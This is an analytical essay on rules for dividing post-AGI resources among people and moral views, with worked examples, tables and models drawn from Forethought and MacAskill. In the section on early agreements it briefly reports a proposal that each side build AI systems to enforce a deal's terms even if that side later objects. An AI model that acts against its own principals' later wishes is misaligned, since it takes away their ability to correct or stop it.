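The conditional utilitarian rule can lose more efficiency as the number of people grows. Aziz and colleagues prove that with 100 people, no other allocation could double everyone's score. By the same analysis, with 8.3 billion people and an unlucky pattern of preferences, another allocation could multiply everyone's score by several hundred.

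Typical losses seem much smaller. Aziz and colleagues simulated groups of 3 to 20 people with random preferences over 3 to 20 uses, and compared the sum of everyone's scores with the highest possible sum. The Nash rule averaged between 88% and 98% of that maximum across group sizes, and its worst single result was about 70%. The conditional utilitarian rule did slightly but consistently better, and the egalitarian rule did worst. These results may be a poor guide to how the rules would perform for billions of people whose views fall into large clusters.

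The conditional utilitarian rule is also strategyproof only if people simply like or dislike each use. B and C value the mixed use at 70% of their own favourites, so each has to decide whether to list it as liked. If both list it, the rule puts all ten of their units there and each scores 7. If only C lists it, B scores 8.7 and C scores 1.7.

### How much a liar can gain

A controller that can't prevent lying may still be able to limit the gains from it. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, calculate the largest factor by which lying can raise one person's score. Under the Nash rule, this factor is two, no matter how many people or uses there are. The same is true when people value uses to different degrees, as long as their values show constant or diminishing returns, as all three views in the running example do. Under the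 egalitarian rule, the factor grows with the number of uses.

The proof relies on a property of the Nash allocation. If each person's score under any other allocation is divided by their score under the Nash allocation, the average of these ratios is never more than one. So if a liar more than doubled their own score, the other people's ratios would have to fall below one by more than one in total. That would lower the product of the other people's scores by more than a factor of *e*, about 2.7. But adding one person's report, whether true or false, can lower that product by at most a factor of *e*, so a liar can't more than double their score.

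The paper also proves that no rule with the Nash rule's guarantee for groups whose members all like the same use can have a limit below two. In its simulations of the Nash rule, somebody could gain by lying in almost every case, but never by much. In the bargain between B and C, for instance, lying raised B's score only from 63 to about 69.

A limit on the liar's gain doesn't limit what others lose. If everyone lies, everyone can end up worse off, as B and C did when both hid their interest in the mixed use. The limit also doesn't apply to gains from copying. Under equal shares for every person, C could raise its score from 2 to about 50 by adding copies.

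### If the controller can read people's values

The impossibility theorems assume that the controller has to rely on what people report about their values. If superintelligent AI could reliably infer those values instead, the controller could use an efficient rule without worrying about false reports.

People could still change what they value. Suppose Eve can't pretend to dislike wilderness, so she alters her mind until she really dislikes it and likes observatories instead. The Nash rule then gives 60% to wilderness and 40% to cities. Her old self would score this outcome at 100%, up from 87%, but her new self scores it at only 40%.

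Forethought argues that this could ruin attempts to provide things that many people value, even if everyone's preferences are easy to read. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something everybody values, such as happy civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000 and a galaxy of the shared good at 1, and doesn't care about other people's simulations. If they all choose simulations, each scores 1,000. If they all produce the shared good, each scores 1,000,000.

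Suppose somebody designs a contract for everyone who cares about the shared good. One person alters their mind beforehand so that they no longer care about it, and the designer leaves them out because they would refuse. That person fills their galaxy with simulations while everybody else produces the shared good. By the person's original values, the outcome scores 1,000,999, which is slightly better than joining in. But everyone has the same reason to do this, and if they all do, each is back to 1,000.

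The designer could commit to offering the contract to everyone who had ever cared about the shared good, and to cancelling it if any of them refused. A participant who changed their mind would then wreck the deal, which would be a disaster by their original values. But this could start a race between the designer and the participants to commit first. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve the problem and currently prefers governments with the power to tax.

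Because a sole controller doesn't need anyone's consent, it is in a better position than the designer of a contract to base its plan on the values people held on some past date, so that nobody gains by changing their values afterwards. But people also change their minds for good reasons. Someone who learns that a supposedly happy civilisation feels nothing should be able to stop supporting it. A possible compromise is to let past values determine how much influence each person has and present values determine how they use it. This would remove some of the reward for strategic changes and still leave room for learning, but the controller would have to calculate the bargain twice and explain any differences.

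Reading minds also doesn't stop people from adding copies, splitting a value system into sects or acquiring power before the division. The controller has to deal with these problems through its choice of rule. For example, splitting B into three sects of equal weight raises B's score from 33 to 60 if every value system gets an equal share, but only from 63 to 67.5 under a Nash bargain, where the mixed use already gives B's adherents most of what they want.

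### Settling the terms early

A rule can encourage good conduct only if people foresee it, and foreseeing it also lets them game it. A controller can limit gaming by counting people, value systems and property as they stood on a date that has already passed, which makes any later copying or splitting useless. But rewards for care in developing AI should be public well in advance.

Agreeing on the division before anyone knows who will be in control may also help. In an example from Forethought's March 2026 essay on early agreements, two powers each hold 10 units of resources and have an equal chance of winning control. The winner will have 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each power values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, so the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units. If they agree to share equally, each gets 5,000.

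Both powers would still accept equal shares if one of them had a 90% chance of winning. Above about 92%, the stronger side would rather gamble, so waiting can make agreement impossible. Two powers with linear values would gain almost nothing from the agreement, even at equal odds. But an enforceable agreement would give both kinds of power less reason to race or arm themselves. Forethought suggests that each side could build AI systems that would carry out the terms even if that side later objected, although nobody has tested such systems.

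Individuals could make similar agreements about moral questions. Suppose Annie would be more motivated to do good if she learned that there were objective moral facts, while Adam's motivation doesn't depend on this. They could agree that he will give her some of his resources if extensive reflection by AI finds that such facts exist, and she will give him some of hers if it finds that they don't. Each would then have more influence in the situation where they cared more about it. They can only make this deal before either knows the answer.

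The main worry is that people would commit themselves before they understood what they were giving up. Forethought is more concerned about people who later realise that they made a mistake, even given what they knew at the time, than about people who may just be sorry to have lost a bet. It compares allowing such mistakes to letting children sign long employment contracts.

Forethought suggests several safeguards. People could be required to pass a test showing that they understand the deal, or be allowed to commit only, say, 10% of whatever they might later receive. A future AI system that both sides had agreed to trust could cancel deals that were badly conceived from the start. Agreements could also expire or come up for review, as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 could after 30 years. But parties who know that an agreement is about to expire may race to be in the strongest position when they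 renegotiate.

In the online discussion of finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that the parties to such a deal agree only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser future people or AI systems to interpret them fairly. This would protect people from many early mistakes, but it would give the interpreter a lot of power. If the controller were also the interpreter, the agreement might hardly constrain it.

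A cautious version would start by settling the matters people are most likely to manipulate, such as the date of the head count and whether power affects the allocation. Questions that need more thought, such as which digital minds are persons and what people would want from a galaxy, could wait.

### When the controller games its own rule

The controller has the most opportunity to manipulate the division. It can choose the rule, the weights, the list of value systems, the fallback and the order of decisions, and it may know in advance how each choice will affect its own values.

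Suppose the controller agrees with C. Equal shares for every person would give C a score of 2, and equal shares for every value system would give it 33. A Nash bargain weighted by head count would give it 42, and one with equal weights would give it 63. Each of these rules has a respectable defence, so the controller could raise C's score from 2 to 63 without lying. A controller that agreed with B could maximise a sum of scores weighted by head count, which would give B 90 and C nothing. A scores 100 in all of these cases, so 90 of the 100 people would have no selfish reason to object.

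Weights based on credence are especially easy to abuse because only the controller knows how confident it is in each view. It may also deceive itself, since people tend to find arguments for their own side convincing.

If the controller could read minds, the problem would be worse. Recipients could no longer lie about their values, but they also couldn't easily show that the controller had misread those values. If the controller's AI reported that B's followers cared very little for the mixed use, anyone disputing this would need equally good AI and access to the same evidence.

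The controller could limit its own bias by testing rules on invented cases and choosing one before estimating what any real group values. It could publish the evidence and calculations and give rival groups their own AI systems to check them. It could also give itself the same weight as any other person. These measures would help a controller that wanted to be fair but didn't fully trust its own judgment, although a dishonest controller could fake all of them.

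| Rule | Main weakness | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every person | People add copies, or new people who share their aims | Use a list from a past date, and have new people divide their creator's share |
| Equal shares for every value system | Groups split into sects | Group similar systems, or weight systems by number of adherents |
| Shares by credence | The controller overstates its confidence in its own view | Decide how to estimate credences before seeing who benefits, and use independent advisers |
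| Simulated bargain | Parties exaggerate their dislike of compromise or build up power beforehand | Infer values from earlier evidence, and ignore power and threats when setting the fallback |
| Moral parliament | Factions make side deals or control the agenda | Hold one negotiation over everything, and forbid separate pacts |
| Lottery | People add entrants, and a cruel person may win | Use a list from a past date, guarantee a minimum and ban the worst uses |
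| Shares by past contribution | People take reckless risks in order to be the one who saves the world | Judge people by the results they had reason to expect, and cap the reward |
| Any rule | The controller picks the rule or weights that favour its own values | Choose the rule before knowing whom it favours, and let rival groups check the calculations |

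## How much of the attainable value each rule captures

A rule can be hard to game and still waste most of the resources. The table below scores the main rules on the running example and averages the three views' scores in two ways. The first average assumes the views are equally likely to be right. The second assumes each view's probability of being right equals its share of the population (90% for A, 8% for B and 2% for C).

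| Rule | A | B | C | Average, views equally likely | Average, likelihood by head count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash bargain, equal weights | 100 | 63 | 63 | 75.3% | 96.3% |
| Nash bargain, weighted by head count | 100 | 72 | 42 | 71.3% | 96.6% |
| Parliament, seats by head count | 100 | 73 | 40 | about 71% | 96.6% |
| 10 units for A, then a draw between B and C | 100 | 72 | 18 | 63.3% | 96.1% |
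| Equal shares per value system | 100 | 33 | 33 | 55.6% | 93.3% |
| Equal shares per person | 100 | 8 | 2 | 36.7% | 90.7% |
| One-winner lottery, by head count | 90 | 8 | 2 | 33.3% | 81.7% |

The parliament here is the version that bargains over everything at once, with a lottery as the fallback.

If the views are equally likely to be right, the equal-weight bargain captures more than twice as much value as equal shares per person, and no allocation could do better. Once A has its 10 units, each remaining unit adds one point to B's and C's combined score if B or C uses it alone, and 1.4 points if it goes to mixed use.

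If no mixed use existed, both bargains would fall to 63.3%. B and C would get 45 units each with equal weights, or 72 and 18 with head-count weights, and their scores would total 90 either way. The bargains therefore do better than equal shares per person because they leave no units idle, which raises the average from 36.7% to 63.3%, and because they put units to mixed uses, which adds as much as 12 percentage points more. A controller that couldn't calculate a bargain would still get more than two-thirds of the improvement by reallocating the units that satiable views don't need.

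Private owners could also close much of the gap by trading among themselves. Suppose A's members sell their 80 spare units to B and C in proportion to their membership, so that B holds 72 units and C holds 18. If B and C then strike the deal the Nash formula predicts from that starting point, they score about 80 and 23, and the average rises to 67.7%, compared with 36.7% for equal shares per person without trade.

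The second average differs little between the rules. A has 90% of the weight and gets everything it wants under every rule except the one-winner lottery, which leaves it with nothing 10% of the time. So a controller that is fairly sure satiable values are right has much less at stake in choosing a rule, as long as it doesn't leave people's ordinary wants to a lottery.

By this second measure, the best possible allocation scores 97.2% and gives C nothing. Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron, in *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice*, study the same tension among people who simply like or dislike each use of a budget, where maximising the total can leave a minority with nothing. The five people whose tastes served to show that lying can pay (Ana, Bo, Cleo, Dan and Eve) give a sense of the cost of avoiding this:

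| Rule | Average score of the five | Lowest score (Dan's) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | 80% | 0% |
| Conditional utilitarian | 72% | 20% |
| Maximum Nash product | 70% | 26% |
| Egalitarian | 60% | 50% |
| Uncoordinated equal shares | 58% | 40% |

*Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare* (2020) defines the last rule as giving each person an equal part of the budget, which they divide equally among the uses they like. This rule does worse than the egalitarian rule both on average and for Dan, so in this example failing to coordinate wastes more value than giving strong priority to the worst-off person. How much such losses grow with the number of people depends on how their values are distributed. *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) finds that, in the worst case, guaranteeing everyone a fair share can greatly reduce the total value when there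 are many people. But if people's values are independent and follow familiar distributions, the paper's rules keep a constant fraction of the best possible total, however many people take part.

### What averaging across views assumes

Both averages treat the gap between 0 and 100 as equally important on every view. MacAskill (2025) questions this kind of assumption in a part of *Better Futures* written with Fin Moorhouse. They imagine someone with equal credence in three utilitarian views. One has no upper limit on value, so a wonderful society confined to our solar system is worth only 0.0001 of the best feasible future. The other two have a ceiling, and both value the same society at 0.8. If extinction counts as 0 and the best feasible future as 1 on every view, the society's average value is about 0.53.

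They call this choice of endpoints arbitrary, and give a good reason to distrust it. A view could lose influence just because the universe turned out to be bigger than expected, which would be absurd. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. This made the best feasible future far better according to the unlimited view. Anyone who kept the value of that future at 1 would then have had to give the view less than a billionth of its former weight in choices about familiar, earthly effects.

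Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose rescaling each theory's scores to have the same variance, which they argue gives every theory an equal say. Another method compares views in pairs and looks for outcomes whose value they seem to agree on. MacAskill and Moorhouse try these methods on a choice between two options. The cautious option has a 90% chance of the wonderful small society, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The gamble has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Fixed endpoints strongly favour the cautious option, equal variance makes the two almost equal, and pairwise comparison strongly favours the gamble.

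On both of the methods they find most plausible, the difference between nothing and the best future counts for more on the unlimited view. In the running example, a point for B or C would then count for more than a point for A. If it counted more than about seven times as much, giving A nothing would produce the highest average, because moving A's 10 units into mixed use takes 100 points from A and adds 7 each to B and C. Ninety people would lose everything they wanted so that ten could have slightly more. A controller that finds this unacceptable needs a reason other than the average to guarantee ordinary wants.

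The average is also a weighted sum of scores, which requires a common scale, and a main attraction of the Nash formula was avoiding that requirement. Someone who prefers the Nash formula for that reason can instead compare the rules one view at a time. The head-count bargain is at least as good for every view as either kind of equal share or either lottery, and better for at least one. This holds however the scores are scaled, so scaling affects only the choice among the two bargains and the parliament.

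### Why linear values limit the gains

The 12 points that mixed use adds depend on the assumption that it is worth 70% as much to B and C as their own favourites. Even a nearly perfect mixed use could give each of them only 90, raising their combined score from 90 to 180. If B and C had equal resources, both scores would double. If they started with 72 and 18, B's score would rise by only a quarter, while C's could become five times as high.

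More views would allow larger gains in principle. A hundred linear views with equal resources could each gain up to a hundredfold, but only if some use of those resources were almost ideal by all hundred standards. Forethought doesn't expect such a use to exist in most cases.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give two reasons why even a two-way compromise may be poor. The first is that the best uses of resources may be far better than nearly all others. On a linear view, each region of space contributes separately to total value, so the best future repeats the most efficient arrangement of matter as often as possible. That arrangement might be as large as a planet or as small as a sugar-cube-sized computer. Unless two views favour nearly the same arrangement, most alternatives are probably worth little to at least one of them.

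The second reason is that value may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that doing badly on one loses most of the total. In their simple model with five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future has about 3% of the maximum value. A compromise can also lose most of the value by falling somewhat short on every factor. If it achieved 85% on each of five factors, it would be worth only 44% as much as the best use. That is below 50%, so two equal sides would do better to use their shares of the resources separately.

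Satiable views have more room for error. If A's units were used half as efficiently, 20 units would satisfy it instead of 10. Extra units can't make up for inefficiency in B's case, because B has a use for every unit even at full efficiency.

### Estimates of what compromise could achieve

MacAskill and Moorhouse define a best feasible future as one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of possible outcomes. A near-best future has at least 90% of its value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. In *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought, they consider whether trade between people with different values could lead to a mostly-great future. Their answer depends on which moral view is correct:

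| Correct view | If some resources go to carrying out threats | If nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a reachable ceiling, and good and bad things offset each other before it applies | Likely, unless bad things weigh much more than good ones | Likely |
| Value has a reachable ceiling, and good and bad things count separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value is linear, with no ceiling | Unlikely, unless good mixed uses exist and bad things don't weigh much more | Unlikely, unless good mixed uses exist |

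The second row is the most surprising. Suppose one flourishing star system is enough to reach half of the highest possible value. If good and bad things count separately and symmetrically, one star system of misery also reaches half of the lowest possible value. A civilisation that filled 10^22 star systems with happy people and one with misery would then score at most 50%. Adding more happy people can't compensate, because the value from good things is already near its maximum.

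The ceiling also has to be one that humanity could come near. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, which may be vast or infinite and contain many other civilisations, anything humanity does changes the total only slightly. A curve with a ceiling is almost straight over such a small range, so the view is linear in practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most plausible moral views are hard to satisfy. Their claim is about which moral theories could be correct, so it can be true even if most people want modest things and get them.

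In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about trade and compromise moved him closer to 10%, and after further analysis he settled on 5% to 10%. This range is an informed judgment rather than a calculation, based partly on an estimate of what share of people with linear values would have the right ones. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in *N* had the right altruistic values, such people would make up about 10 in *N* of everyone with linear values. For example, if one person in 100 had the right values, they would be about a tenth of those competing for distant galaxies.

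If the estimate is roughly right, modest improvements in the rule matter a lot. MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future that, if we survive, achieves 10% of its potential value. Raising that 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating all risk of not surviving. MacAskill and Moorhouse also list concentrated power as an obstacle to a mostly-great future, since a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. A sole controller can remove this obstacle by including more people, which raises the question of how many it needs.

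### Rare altruists and their rivals

In Forethought's model of "bodhisattvas" and rivals, easygoing people bid for nearby space and the two rarer groups divide the distant galaxies. Suppose that each person who shares power has a chance *p* of being a bodhisattva and a chance *q* of being a rival. With *N* such people, the expected value of the future is

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*].

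The term in brackets is the chance that the group contains at least one bodhisattva or rival. When *N* is large, this chance is almost 1, and the value levels off at *p*/(*p* + *q*). Adding more people then makes the result less variable but no better on average.

Forethought adds a version with "destroyers", any one of whom would reduce the value of the future to zero. The table uses one in 10,000 for both *p* and *q*, as in Forethought's illustration, and one in a million for the chance of being a destroyer.

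| People sharing power | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 8.3 billion | 50% | almost 0% |

The true rates are very uncertain. Forethought estimates *p* by multiplying the chances of a strong commitment to doing good (0.1% to 50%), the right way of reflecting (10% to 50%) and the right starting intuitions (1% to 100%). The result ranges from one person in a million to one in four. Rivals may be about as common as bodhisattvas, since they also need to care how people use distant galaxies. If rivals were a hundred times as common, the value would level off at about 1%.

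Combining this with the benefits of funding shared goods and of reflecting among people who disagree, Forethought suggests that the best number of powerholders is between 10^4 and 10^6. It thinks the true figure is probably higher, because the model leaves out fairness and the bad character of many people who seize power. The model also assumes that the correct view is linear, that bodhisattvas and rivals are equally rich on average, and that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen living people. A thousand colleagues who took power together would be much more alike, so they might count as only a few people.

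The value captured levels off long before a controller has included everyone alive. A random sample of a million people would do about as well on average, but that is not a good reason to exclude everyone else. Destroyers are a danger only if somebody gives them the means to destroy, as a controller would by handing out private estates without supervision. Under a joint plan, the controller can decline to carry out their wishes.

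The model also bears on whether to count people or value systems. Suppose that 830,000 people are bodhisattvas with the same values, and another 830,000 are rivals who each want the universe full of copies of themselves. If distant space is divided by head count, the bodhisattvas get half. If each value system gets an equal share, the bodhisattvas get one share out of 830,001, because every rival counts as a separate system. Equal shares per value system protect rare views, but can leave almost nothing for a view that many people share.

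Giving each person an equal share does no better unless people can trade. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, bodhisattvas would start with 0.01% of the resources. They reach 50% in the model only because easygoing people trade them distant space for something they want more. A ban on selling shares would prevent this gain unless the controller reallocated unused space.

Having more powerholders can also improve their values. Forethought points out that a lone ruler may hear only from flatterers, and thinks that most of the benefit of having equals who disagree comes from going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred. This works only if the powerholders argue with each other.

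### Goods that everyone values a little

The altruists in this model are rare and highly committed, but nearly everyone might instead care slightly about the same thing. Forethought traces this idea to Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that the relief of poverty benefited him equally whether he or somebody else paid for it. *Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020) illustrates it with nobles and peasants. Money is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about a peasant's welfare than about their own. A dollar given away is worth one cent to the giver. But if a tax on all the nobles delivers $1,000 to peasants for every dollar it takes from any one noble, that noble gets ten dollars' worth of satisfaction per dollar paid.

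Suppose each person's score is *x* + *my*, where *x* is the amount of their own private good, *y* is the total amount of the shared good, and *m* is the value of a unit of the shared good relative to a private unit. If *N* people each move one unit from private to shared use, each gives up 1 and gains *mN*, so the move is worthwhile if *N* ≥ 1/*m*. The same formula applies to mixed use between two equal sides, with *N* = 2, so mixed use has to be worth at least 50% as much as each side's favourite.

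In the example of a million people who each own a galaxy, *m* is one-thousandth, so any group of 1,000 or more could benefit from a deal. If all million take part, each gains a thousandfold.

Someone who filled all million galaxies with copies of themselves would score a million. A private share gives them a millionth of that, and the joint plan, despite being a thousandfold gain, gives them only a thousandth. By the standards of a person who cares only about the shared good, however, the joint plan raises the future from worthless to perfect. A lottery with one winner wouldn't fund the shared good at all, because the winner would still prefer copies.

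Forethought also works through a version with satiable wants. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them to spend on personal comforts, copies of themselves and a shared good. Each person's score is √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10^−12)*g*, where *x* is their spending on comforts, *y* is their spending on copies and *g* is everyone's combined spending on the shared good.

| Who decides | Comforts | Copies | Shared good |
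|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion people, together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

When everyone acts together, each dollar a person gives up puts $10 billion into the shared good, which is worth 0.05 to them, twice as much as a dollar's worth of copies. Each person also cuts spending on comforts from $400 to $100, because the last $300 would be worth less to them than putting it into the shared good. With fewer than 5 billion people, the shared good would get nothing. Forethought considers values of *m* between one and one-millionth quite plausible, so the group might need anywhere from a few people to a million.

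Economists have long held that people who decide separately how much to give will underfund public goods, as *Funding Public Projects* (2020) notes. The paper focuses more on another kind of waste, in which people contribute but the money goes to the wrong mix of goods. It recommends dividing voluntary contributions by the maximum Nash product rule, which a controller with equal weights would also use to divide the whole stock of resources.

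Private owners might try to fund a shared good with an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others sign. A contract that needs every signature fails if one person refuses. If it needs 90%, each person may hope that enough others will sign without them. Forethought calculates that with 1,000 people who value spending on the shared good at 1% as much as spending on themselves, such a contract has about a 33% chance of taking effect. With 100 million people who value it at 0.001% as much, the chance is only 0.001%, even though each signer would pay $1 and get a benefit worth $900. A sole controller can fund the good without signatures, provided it knows that people value it.

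The result fails for some preferences. Many people seem to spend a fixed fraction of their money on good causes, whatever it achieves, and rarely give more when they learn that a charity is far more effective than they thought. Coordination would let such people's resources produce more of the shared good, but they wouldn't put more of their resources into it.

For others, spreading resources more widely can even reduce funding. Suppose each person wants only one unit of private goods and values a unit of the shared good at 0.01. If one person owns all 100 units, they give 99 to the shared good. If 20 people own 5 units each and agree to contribute equally, each gains 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 for every unit they give. That is less than they gain from their unit of private goods, so they buy those first and leave 80 units for the shared good. The single owner gives more only because the other 19 people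 go without private goods, so this is a poor argument for concentrating resources.

People may also gain more by cooperating within a smaller group than with everyone. In an example from Forethought, a nationalist values copies of themselves at 1 per unit, their nation's good at 0.01 and the universal good at 0.0001. Cooperating with a billion compatriots makes each unit they contribute to the nation's good worth 10 million to them, while cooperating with all ten billion people makes each unit they contribute to the universal good worth only 1 million. If every nation were like this, an efficient plan would fund ten national projects and nothing universal.

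A controller that keeps everything might still have its own reason to fund shared goods. Under evidential decision theory, people should judge an act partly by what it would indicate about the world. If the universe contains many civilisations too distant to contact, a controller's choice may be evidence of what similar decision-makers elsewhere will choose. Forethought argues that a controller that funds something they would all value gets evidence that many of them are funding it too. Even a dictator could then consider the shared good worth funding. The argument gives no reason to a controller that rejects this disputed theory of choice or doubts that such decisions are closely enough related.

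### When the right view has no supporters

All of these gains depend on what people already care about or could come to care about. Suppose the correct view is D, a linear view that nobody in the running example holds and that assigns no value to what A, B and C want. D scores zero under every rule in the first table. A controller that weights views by credence can give D a share, but this doesn't always raise the average. If the four views are equally likely to be right, the equal-weight bargain without D averages 56.5%. Moving 10 units from mixed use to D lowers this to 55.5%, because those units were worth 14 points to B and C together and are worth only 10 to D. If B and C are equally likely to be right, the move raises the average only if D is more than 1.4 times as likely as either.

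D would do better if somebody discovered it in time. Forethought describes "superreflectors", people who would ask superintelligent AI to make the best case for every known value system and to invent millions of new ones. If between one person in 10 and one in 10,000 would do this, a group of 10,000 would probably include at least one. A controller could do the same work itself before allocating anything.

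D can be funded without a devoted supporter if many people care about it slightly. If all 8.3 billion people alive valued it at one-millionth of their own projects, each would value a joint plan to fund it 8,300 times as much as keeping their own resources. Forethought sees some reason for hope because, if there are objective moral truths, many people might give at least some weight to the best use of resources. But if people learn what D recommends and don't care about it at all, no rule based on what they want will fund it. The controller would then have to impose D on its own authority or leave it unfunded.

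### Worthless and harmful aims

People can also agree on the wrong thing, so that successful coordination makes the future worse by other standards. Forethought gives the examples of leaving vast regions of space as nature preserves, which it thinks might be worth nothing, and punishing wrongdoers excessively, which would be worse than nothing. Suppose D sees a tenth of the best possible value in B's and C's own uses but none in their mixed use. D would score 9 if B and C drew lots for the 90 units, and 0 if they reached the equal-weight bargain. Forethought doubts that this effect is usually large enough to make coordination bad, because most people's values don't directly oppose each other.

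Bargaining does not protect against a participant who wants something terrible. Suppose the controller adds a sadist's view to the equal-weight bargain, everyone's fallback is zero, and each unit filled with suffering lowers every other view's score by one point. Under the Nash formula, the sadist gets about 11 units. A's score drops to 89 and B's and C's to 44 each, so the average for those three views falls from 75.3% to about 59%. If the sadist instead replaces one of A's members and the weights follow head count, the sadist gets slightly less than one unit, close to an equal share.

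The harm this does depends on which view is correct. If the 8.3 billion people alive divided 10^22 stars equally, one sadist among them would own over a trillion. On a linear view that weighs good and bad equally, the sadist's share would hardly affect the total, but on the view that counts good and bad things separately, a single star system of misery is enough to prevent a mostly-great future. On that view, the controller has to enforce a ban on such uses almost perfectly.
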